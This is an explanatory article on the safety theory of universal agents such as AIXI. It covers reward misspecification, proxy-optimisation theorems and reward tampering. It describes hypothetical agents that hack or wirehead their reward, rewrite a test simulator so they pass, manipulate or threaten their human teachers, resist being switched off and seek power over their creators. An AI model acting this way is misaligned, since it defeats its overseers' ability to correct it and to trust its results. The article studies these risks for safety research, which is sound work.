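# Safety problems of universal agents: specifying reward, tampering with reward, and steering very capable learners

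## What is a universal agent, and why study its safety?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a learner that can cope with any environment a computer program could produce. Nobody has built one, and the pure form is impossible to build. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and developed in a 2005 book. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. It receives numerical rewards and chooses each action to maximise the total reward it expects over its lifetime. A single equation determines everything it does, so researchers can prove theorems about its behaviour in situations that matter for safety, such as when it finds a way to alter its own reward or when its operators want to switch it off.

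### Actions, observations and rewards

The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of from correct answers. The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$ (such as a limb movement), and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a reward $r_k$, which is a single number. Rewards can be sparse; a chess player might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action, or its probabilities, for every possible history.

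Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pictures the agent and its environment as two computers joined by two tapes. Each writes on the tape that the other reads, and each has a working memory that the other cannot access. AIXI therefore stands outside its environment, as a person playing a video game stands outside the game. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat this comparison in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Hutter justifies separating reward from observation by saying that people will eventually be the environment and want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. In this design, they do so through the reward, a single number sent to the agent each cycle.

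The value of a policy is the total future reward one expects from following it. If the interaction never ends, that total can be infinite, and the usual cure is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 by which reward loses weight with each step of delay. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define the return from time $t$ as

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots)$$

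and the value as its expectation, given the policy, the environment and the history so far. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ keeps the result between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie there. With $\gamma = 0.99$, everything more than 459 steps away adds at most 0.01 to the return, so the discount factor works as a soft planning horizon. Nothing in the theory picks the right one; the designer has to.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates value with a toy case. A safe action always pays 1, while a risky one ends the interaction half the time and otherwise pays 2. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 1/2$, which is extremely impatient, always playing safe has value 1 and always taking the risk has value 2/3.

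### Building AIXI

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers all the computable ones. Each program $q$ for a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, represents one possible environment. The program reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. Before any experience, a program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s for predicting sequences. He derived it by supposing that coin flips fill the input tape of $U$ with random bits, in which case a particular program of length $\ell$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$.

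Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. For a string $x$, the complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$. A string of one million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. For a typical random string of that length, no program that prints it is much shorter than the string. The shortest program for $x$ contributes the largest term to the prior probability of $x$, which is therefore at least $2^{-K(x)}$. Many papers give an environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Switching to another universal machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter that translates between the machines. No algorithm computes $K$, but one can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs, without ever knowing whether the shortest has been found.

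The universal prior is a semimeasure, which means that the probabilities of all one-symbol extensions of a string may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. In a probability distribution, the two would be equal. Some probability is missing because some programs stop producing output, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can filter out those programs. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies.

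The agent then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For deterministic programs, this means discarding every program whose output differs from what the agent saw, while the rest keep their relative weights. The same method covers noisy environments, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones. Solomonoff's central result is that these predictions converge to the truth whenever the truth is computable. Hutter derives a bound on the error in the deterministic case, where the error at each step is 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. The squared errors, summed over all time, come to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K$, where $K$ is the sequence's complexity in bits, or about 0.35 per bit. Because this sum is finite, the errors shrink to zero, and the predictor becomes almost certain of each next symbol.

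What remains is planning. AIXI goes through every course of action open to it and every reply the environment might give, adds up the reward in each of these futures, and weights it by the programs that would bring it about. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. With $e_i$ short for the pair $o_i r_i$, the observation and reward of cycle $i$, it amounts to this:

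$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, make $U$ print exactly the observations and rewards $e_1$ to $e_m$. Each such program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so the sum is the total prior weight of that sequence. Everything before cycle $k$ is fixed, so programs that contradict it are excluded from the sum, and the formula needs no separate term for updating. The bracket adds up the reward from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$ of the agent's life. Each $\sum$ over an $e$ averages over the environment's possible replies, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point in the imagined future. The two alternate because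 the agent will choose its later actions after seeing the earlier replies. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action itself, whereas a plain $\max$ would return the reward it earns.

This version has a fixed lifetime and no discounting. The more common modern form, which Kim and Lee use, replaces the finite sum with the discounted return. It also combines all the environments into one weighted mixture, $\xi$ (xi). AIXI is then the policy with the highest value in $\xi$, and its name is "AI" followed by "xi".

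### A small example

Suppose one cycle is left and only two programs fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. (In the real calculation infinitely many programs would fit, but the arithmetic is the same.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when divided by their total. Action A earns 0.5 in both environments. Action B earns 0.7 in the environment with the shorter program and nothing in the other.

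A is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and B is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56, so AIXI takes B. Without normalising, the values would be about 0.078 and 0.088. AIXI would still take B, which is why the equation can omit that step.

AIXI only narrowly prefers B, which is worth more than A only while the favourable environment has more than about 71 per cent of the weight. If that environment's program had been 4 bits long, the weights would have been 2/3 and 1/3, B would have been worth 0.47, and AIXI would have chosen A. Program lengths depend on the machine $U$, and the history doesn't determine which machine to use. More experience usually outweighs a one-bit difference, but only if it is the right experience. If the agent takes B and gets 0.7, it can rule out the rival program. If it takes A, it gets 0.5 either way and learns nothing. With a longer life ahead, AIXI would count what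 it might learn from B as part of B's worth, since better information leads to more reward later. But it places no separate value on exploring, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that it learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly but in general not the value of actions it never takes.

### Where the model comes from, and how much of it runs

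The equation combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory solves the problem of acting when the environment's probabilities are known, and Solomonoff's theory solves the problem of prediction when they are unknown. Hutter's 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, joined them by replacing the true probabilities in decision theory with the universal prior. The fullest current treatment is a 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt.

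*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI beyond human level whose fourteen authors include Hutter, treats AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence in the exact sense that no agent can expect more reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

AIXI is incomputable. Hutter describes it more precisely as limit-computable, meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI may be harder to compute than this, unless one accepts actions slightly worse than the best.

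AIXI can be approximated. AIXItl, from Hutter's early work, limits the length $l$ and running time $t$ of the programs it considers, and Hutter shows that it beats every other agent within the same limits. Its computation time is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, so each extra bit of program length doubles the computation. A more usable approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, combines a data compression technique with a search method from computer Go. Around 2011, it learned noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues still consider the algorithms that approximate AIXI impractical, because the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal gain in performance.

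### Why study an agent that nobody can build?

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compare the work with astronautics before Sputnik, when people worked out what physical law implied for spaceflight but could not yet launch a rocket into orbit. Unlike testing, a proof about a class of agents covers systems nobody has built yet. According to Muehlhauser and Hibbard, AIXI was the first model of general intelligent behaviour specified completely enough to allow such proofs. They add that the safety results they discuss do not depend on infinite computation, since variants of AIXI that a finite computer could run have the same problems.

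AIXI's unlimited computation is useful for studying safety because it rules out poor reasoning as the cause of misbehaviour. If an ordinary program misbehaves, a more capable version might understand its makers better or foresee the damage. AIXI already has perfect memory and unlimited time to think, and it plans to the end of its life. So if a theorem shows that AIXI would seize its reward signal, better reasoning will not remove the behaviour, and the cause must be what the agent maximises or what it believes.

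Leike and Hutter prove that an unlucky choice of the machine $U$ can make AIXI behave very badly. For example, AIXI may stick to an arbitrary fixed policy because it expects a bad outcome if it deviates. This agent fails because its prior is bad, so we learn most about the objective from proofs of failure that hold for all reasonable priors.

The opposing view is that idealised agents are misleading, and some of the strongest support for it comes from people who work on them. Leike and Hutter conclude that their results undermine all the optimality properties then known for AIXI and make it "a relative theory", dependent on the choice of $U$. Genewein and colleagues concede that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one, and that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Muehlhauser and Hibbard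 report that some experts see no path from approximations of AIXI to human-level AI. A sceptic could add that the pure reward maximiser is a questionable starting point, because developers train today's leading systems mainly to predict the next token of text, with reinforcement learning as a secondary method.

These objections seem strong against treating AIXI as a forecast, but much weaker against using it as a counterexample. The claim that enough intelligence makes any reward maximiser safe can be refuted by one highly intelligent reward maximiser that is unsafe. No theorem about AIXI can show whether trained neural networks resemble it in the relevant ways.

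### Misspecification, tampering and loss of control

Hutter imagined a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI, with a reward that combines its own condition, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from a teacher. If it were released into society, would it hack its own reward system or threaten the teacher? At the time, he called most such questions "essentially unexplored". The robot example helps separate three problems that are easily confused.

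Suppose the teacher wants a clean kitchen and presses a reward button whenever the kitchen looks clean from the doorway. The robot hides the dirty pans in a cupboard. In this example of reward misspecification, the button works as designed, but it rewards the robot for making the kitchen look clean, whether or not it is clean.

Now suppose the robot takes the button from the teacher and holds it down, or rewires the receiver. This is reward tampering, which means changing how the reward is produced, measured or delivered. It is often called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains. A better test of cleanliness would stop the robot from hiding pans, but the robot could still get reward by holding down the button, whatever the state of the kitchen. Frightening the teacher into pressing the button is also tampering if we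 regard the teacher's judgement as part of the machinery that produces the reward.

The AIXI equation does not make this distinction. It has a term for the reward the agent receives, $r_i$, but none for whether the kitchen is clean. Hiding the pans and stealing the button both enter the calculation as sequences of actions after which the surviving programs print high rewards. The distinction matters to the designer, who can compare the behaviour with its intended purpose and needs a different fix in each case. Hutter guessed that the robot would probably not hack its reward system, because the habit would kill it and so reduce its long-term reward. He also referred readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, which, as Muehlhauser and Hibbard summarise it, found that several kinds of advanced agent would hack their reward systems.

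People can lose control of an agent even if the reward measures the right thing and nobody can tamper with the signal. The teacher may still want to stop, correct or replace the robot, and a robot that expects more reward from carrying on has a reason to resist. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would "arguably" seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward they chose to administer. Much depends on what reward the agent expects after being switched off.

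## How hard is it to specify a safe goal?

The owner of the robot that hides dirty pans in a cupboard can improve the reward by checking the cupboard before pressing the button. Washing up may then be the easiest way for a clumsy robot to get the reward. A more capable robot has more options, including some its owner never considered, and it takes whichever scores highest. A reward that works for a weak learner can therefore fail for a strong one, even if nobody tampers with the button.

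The difficulty of specifying a safe goal is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In machine learning, the measure is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward that the designer cares about but can't write down. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The paper calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one, and concludes that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise.

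Experiments suggest that a flawed proxy for the true goal can lead to worse results when agents are more capable or optimise it further. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four environments and scored them by the true reward. With some proxies, the true reward dropped suddenly as the models grew. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that optimising a proxy beyond some critical point often lowers true performance in a wide range of environments.

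### Goals with something missing or misweighted

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early formal account of how this happens. In its model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot's proxy includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further to gain more of an attribute that the proxy includes.

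Their example is a recommendation system. Its designer values the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total is 14.1.

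Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under a technical condition, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the neglected attributes can fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the attributes may not be able to fall that far, in which case optimising the proxy may still be better than doing nothing. The technical condition also rules out any measure of value with a lower bound. Neth proposes the simpler condition that some neglected attribute is above its minimum today, and that if it fell to its minimum, the world would be worse than it is now, whatever else improved. This is plausible for community well-being, and it is enough to show that optimising the proxy eventually does harm.

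An agent can still go wrong when its goal names every attribute that matters. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine a restaurant agent that, like its owners, values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weighs the two differently from its owners, it may serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction altogether. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that is correct except that it also rewards a means to the end, at one-twentieth of the reward for the end. Pursuing the end commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state, so it gets more reward on average by staying with the means forever.

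Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can agree with the true values almost everywhere and still be catastrophic. They take a function that matches the designer's values and add a narrow spike at the worst possible state. Unless the designer's test demands a perfect match, a thin enough spike will pass it, and a sufficiently powerful optimiser will then seek out that state. This proves only that such proxies exist. Estimating how likely they are would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Cross and colleagues consider a preference for simple functions, but the estimate would then depend on the choice of universal machine. The same dependence is the weak point of AIXI's prior.

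### Two baselines for catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. In their model, a designer has a true reward function $r^*$, which gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything a coding agent will ever observe. The designer fixes a proxy $\hat r$ in advance, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The agent knows its true environment, so it is better informed than AIXI, which has to learn about its environment. Giving the agent a utility function instead of a reward would not help here, because the designer would still have to specify one.

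Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. One is an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network has such a policy, and it will probably fall over and lie there. The best average true reward that any uninformed policy can achieve is called the *contemporary value* $V_0$, because they think of it as the designer's situation before deploying any AI.

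The other baseline is an uninformed reward, where the agent understands its environment perfectly but maximises a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. For example, if an untrained network turned the robot's camera images into rewards, a superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to produce whatever images the network scored highly, and people would probably not want to live in the result. The best average true reward from maximising an uninformed goal is the *primordial value* $\bar V$. Marklund and colleagues expect $\bar V$ to be close to zero and $V_0$ to be well above it.

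By their definition, an outcome is catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines. The threshold must be at least $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and at most $V_0$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformed goal. A catastrophe in this sense is not the worst possible result, because an agent that tried to minimise the true reward would do even worse.

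One example is a coding agent that manages the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing or acts at random, the grid runs much as before, because it takes skill to get even a harmful change accepted. But suppose the agent maximises a reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so the number of outages falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The agent also tampers with its reward by rewriting the simulator to pass the tests, but loosening the thresholds is not tampering. A designer who thought of this trick could forbid it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

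### How many bits a safe goal needs

Theorem 1 puts a number on the difficulty. It relies on the attainability of an outcome, which is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments that the agent might be in. Let $p_{\text{att}}$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent's average true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then, under assumptions to which we will return,

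$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\text{KL}}\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. If the designer conveys the goal in a message of fixed length, such as a data set of human judgements, the message must be at least that many bits long.

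The second factor on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another. For probabilities $p$ and $q$, it is

$$d_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ of 0.001, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂ 500 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5005, or about 4 bits. The proxy must then contain about 4 billion bits (500 megabytes) if the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a billion, and about 500 terabytes if that attainability is one in $10^{15}$.

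Five hundred megabytes is roughly a thousand novels in plain text. A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices would need at least 4 billion of them to specify that much. For 500 terabytes, each person on Earth would have to make about half a million choices.

Attainability affects the bound far more than the other numbers do. Lowering the baseline term from one in a thousand to one in a million only raises the divergence from 4 bits to 9, whereas making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies the bound by a thousand. With an attainability of one in a thousand, the bound is 500 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph.

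### Why the bits multiply

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a toy problem. Number the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each is safe with probability 0.001, say, and a safe outcome has a true reward of 1 while an unsafe one has 0. Each is also attainable with probability $1/L$, independently of whether it is safe. Every policy leads to exactly one attainable outcome, and 90 per cent of policies, say, lead to safe ones. (They match the first safe policy with the first attainable safe outcome, the second with the second, and so on, and do the same for the unsafe ones.)

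An agent that picks a policy blindly is safe 90 per cent of the time, because most policies are safe. An agent that maximises an uninformed goal is safe only 0.1 per cent of the time, because it picks the attainable outcome that scores highest on that goal, and safe outcomes are rare.

If the outcomes are instead sorted at random into $L$ boxes, and only the contents of one randomly drawn box are attainable, each outcome still has a $1/L$ chance of being attainable. The agent knows which box was drawn and takes the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. The designer had to write the proxy without knowing the draw, so about half of all the boxes must have a safe top-ranked outcome to reach a threshold of 0.5.

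For a single box, a proxy with no information has a 0.001 chance of ranking a safe outcome first, and raising that chance to 0.5 takes at least 4 bits. No two boxes share an outcome, and safety in one box gives no information about safety in another, so the total for all $L$ boxes is at least $4L$ bits. Concentrating on some of the boxes doesn't reduce this total. A designer who wanted to be certain of a safe favourite in half the boxes, and ignored the rest, would need about 10 bits for each box in that half, which averages 5 bits per box overall instead of 4.

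The proof of the general theorem uses a similar idea. Averaged over environments, the agent can't reach any one outcome with probability above $p_{\text{att}}$, so its performance depends on roughly the top $1/p_{\text{att}}$ outcomes in the proxy's ranking. Marklund and colleagues compare this list to a contingency plan. If the first safe outcome is out of reach, the agent needs another. At an attainability of one in a billion, it would go through about a billion outcomes before finding one it could bring about.

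### How much depends on the assumptions?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Taken literally, this means we could learn that a designer approves of one future and still have no idea what they would think of another that differs by a single email. Real people's preferences don't work this way, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known categories. The true reward can be the same throughout a category, but rewards in different categories remain independent. The bound keeps its form, but $p_{\text{att}}$ now refers to the most attainable category. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a category is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it.

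That argument seems right for narrow categories and doubtful for broad ones. A competent operator could probably find a way to bring about "the grid runs as it did last year" in most environments. If even one category has an attainability of 0.5, the 4 billion bits in the earlier example shrink to 8. The goal could still be hard to specify, but a bound that low is little evidence that it is. So whether the result is alarming depends on how finely human values divide up the possible futures, and nobody has measured that.

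For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues guess that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Writing out a whole course of events may take terabytes, but the theorem counts only the information needed to pick out a safe one, which was 4 bits in the example above. That information would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

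The theorem also assumes that what is attainable is unrelated to what is desirable. This is questionable too, since people form their preferences in the world they live in and tend to want things that are possible there. And the bound gives the number of bits needed, but not how hard they are to obtain. Much of what people have written reveals something about what they want, and a designer can use it without asking anyone new questions.

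Despite these doubts, the theorem has a stronger conclusion than the spike construction. Cross and colleagues show that at least one bad proxy can pass the designer's test, and they assume very little. Marklund and colleagues assume much more, but under their assumptions *every* way of producing a proxy with too few bits leads, on average, to catastrophe.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

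In all these cases, the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Marklund and colleagues call such goals consequentialist and contrast them with deontological goals, which apply to the agent's actions themselves. Training a system to imitate people is one way to give it a deontological goal.

In the toy problem, suppose the designer rewards the agent only for following policy number 1. This goal carries no information about the true reward, yet an agent that maximises it is safe 90 per cent of the time, the same as one that picks a policy at random. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rewards for outcomes.

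To specify a goal that judges only actions, the designer has to know which actions are good. A goal that judges outcomes can reward an agent for curing cancer even if the designer doesn't know how to do it. Marklund and colleagues see the promise of superintelligence in such tasks, and a goal that judges only actions gives up much of that promise. The distinction between the two kinds of goal is also less clear in practice, because an agent can observe a log of its own commands, so a reward for outcomes could penalise certain commands. A designer could combine the two by rewarding the cure while forbidding particular methods, but would then have to think of the dangerous methods in advance.

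The theorem also concerns agents that actually maximise a fixed goal. Developers often train a system with reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it without further learning. The deployed system does not explicitly maximise anything, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might behave as if it did.

### Optimising only a little

Theorem 3 is more encouraging. It describes an agent that starts with a random choice among the best uninformed policies and shifts only part of the way towards those that the proxy favours. If $P_0(\pi)$ is the starting probability of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat f(\pi)$ is its expected proxy reward, the new probability is proportional to

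$$P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$$

where $\lambda$ measures the optimisation pressure. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent ignores the proxy, and as $\lambda$ grows it concentrates on the policies that score highest. The theorem says that, however few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy within that limit and some positive $\lambda$ for which the agent does better on average than $V_0$. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. It requires only that some of the starting policies turn out better than others.

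The proof uses a poor proxy, the true reward multiplied by a tiny number $\eta$ plus random noise. A small enough $\eta$ brings the proxy's information about the true reward below any positive limit. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the average true reward initially increases at a rate of $\eta$ times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so some small amount of pressure must increase the average true reward.

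To see how the benefit can turn into harm, suppose an agent starts with 1,000 equally likely policies. Of these, 500 have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0, and 499 have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 1. The last policy is a disaster, with a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 2.

| Pressure $\lambda$ | Average true value | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
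| 1 | 0.54 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 98% |

At $\lambda = 3$ the average is close to its best, but the disaster is 37 times as likely as at the start. Theorem 3 is about the average, so it does not guarantee that the chance of catastrophe stays low. It also does not specify which $\lambda$ to use, and finding the best one would require knowing the true reward.

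Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways. They often keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, and a related approach keeps an agent close to a policy that people trust. Cross and colleagues favour quantilisers, which pick from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Another option is to stop optimising when things start getting worse. Neth points out that this only requires people to notice the direction of change, but that things might get worse from the first step. All these methods give up some of what a more capable agent could achieve.

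For that reason, Marklund and colleagues suggest learning human preferences online, by updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer could correct the agent after seeing what it does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or pick up clues from its surroundings. Theorem 1 does not cover this case because it applies only to proxies fixed in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had shown that regular updates can make up for an incomplete proxy in their model. But Neth replies that their method requires the designer to measure how much each attribute matters in each state, and that a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Marklund and colleagues don't prove that online learning avoids catastrophe and leave the question to future work. Online learning also creates a new risk, because an agent that learns its goal from people's feedback may be able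 to influence that feedback.

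## Why would the agent tamper with its reward signal?

An agent whose reward comes from people can get more of it by influencing them. Hutter wrote in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might psychologically manipulate or threaten its human teachers. He regarded this as a general problem with successful AI, not just AIXI, because anything more intelligent than people could manipulate them. He expected AIXI to leave its own reward system alone because of the long-term consequences, just as most people avoid hard drugs.

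In 2001, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin suggested that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) concedes that this proposal has the same weakness, because the agent might alter people to make them express more happiness.

### When tampering pays

Suppose a robot earns 0.6 per step for honest work, and the highest possible reward is 1. It could instead spend ten steps rewiring its reward receiver, earning nothing in that time, and then get 1 at every step for ever. In the normalised units used so far, honest work is worth 0.6. Tampering is worth $\gamma^{10}$, because the delay multiplies a constant reward of 1 by the discount factor ten times. The robot tampers if

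$$\gamma^{10} > 0.6,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma > 0.6^{1/10}\approx 0.95$$

The robot keeps working at $\gamma = 0.9$, where tampering is worth only 0.35, but tampers at $\gamma = 0.99$, where it is worth 0.90. Making the receiver harder to reach only raises the discount factor above which the robot tampers. If the rewiring took 100 steps, the robot would still tamper at a discount factor above 0.995.

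The same calculation applies to Hutter's comparison with drugs. Suppose the tampering robot neglects its battery and stops for good after 100 steps of full reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, tampering is worth 0.57, slightly less than honest work. So Hutter is right about a robot that has to choose between the reward and the charger. But a robot that has rewired its receiver doesn't have to choose, because it can still see the charger and walk over to it.

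### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced a general model of tampering, in which a *delusion box* sits between the environment and the agent's senses. The box stands for any mechanism that lets the agent change what it observes. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action, such as moving a limb, and a small program $d$ for the box to run. When the inner environment (the real kitchen, in the robot's case) sends an observation $o^e$, the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent has to discover from experience that its actions have two parts.

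Ring and Orseau consider four agents. All are built like AIXI, but they differ in what they maximise and how they weigh the future.

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It programs the box to replace this number with 1 and can let everything else through. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if honest work would earn the full 1 in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

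$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is 71 per cent when $\bar r = 0.6$ and 91 per cent when $\bar r = 0.9$. If honest work earned the maximum, the threshold would be 100 per cent, and this argument would give the agent no reason to tamper.

The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of this utility. It programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If real success takes ten steps and the fake series takes three, faking has 128 times the value, so the agent uses the box when $P$ exceeds 1/128. Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't remove the problem if the agent's observations determine whether it has reached the goal.

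The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The number of mistakes it makes is roughly the number of bits needed to identify its environment under its prior. Identifying the whole environment takes more bits than establishing that it contains a delusion box, so the agent learns about the box first. It then programs the box to print something trivial, such as endless zeros, and predicts perfectly from then on.

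The knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations it cannot predict, because those rule out the most hypotheses about its environment. The box is of little use to it, because the agent wrote the program and so learns nothing from the output. The box also blocks observations of the inner environment that could teach it something. Ring and Orseau argue that a version of this agent that already knows its environment won't use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

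They also compare the agents with human drug users. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like addicts, because they have to replace their observations and so blind themselves to the world. The reward-seeking agent only needs to change one number. It keeps its senses and its ability to reason, so it lacks the handicap that Hutter's comparison depends on.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, although they give proofs where they can. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) notes that the arguments are not complete proofs and that they work for any prior, not only AIXI's. For the reward-seeking agent, the inequality follows from its premises, but nobody has shown that $P$ will ever rise above the threshold. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to find the box. With an unlucky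 prior of the kind Leike and Hutter describe, AIXI might never find it.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, illustrates the idea in a small grid world. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward arrives as the largest number feasible in JavaScript, about $10^{16}$, which is far more than it can get by playing honestly. This advantage depends a lot on the size of the number, though. When rewards can't exceed 1, as in Ring and Orseau's model, tampering gains the agent only the difference between 1 and the reward it would get honestly.

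Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Hibbard replies that this agent's utility function is very specialised, and that designers need a way to avoid self-delusion in agents built for many purposes.

### The box and the camera

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent will come across a way to alter its observations. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give a reason why it would look for one in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argue that an agent that learns about its goal through observations can never distinguish the message about its goal from what that message refers to. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

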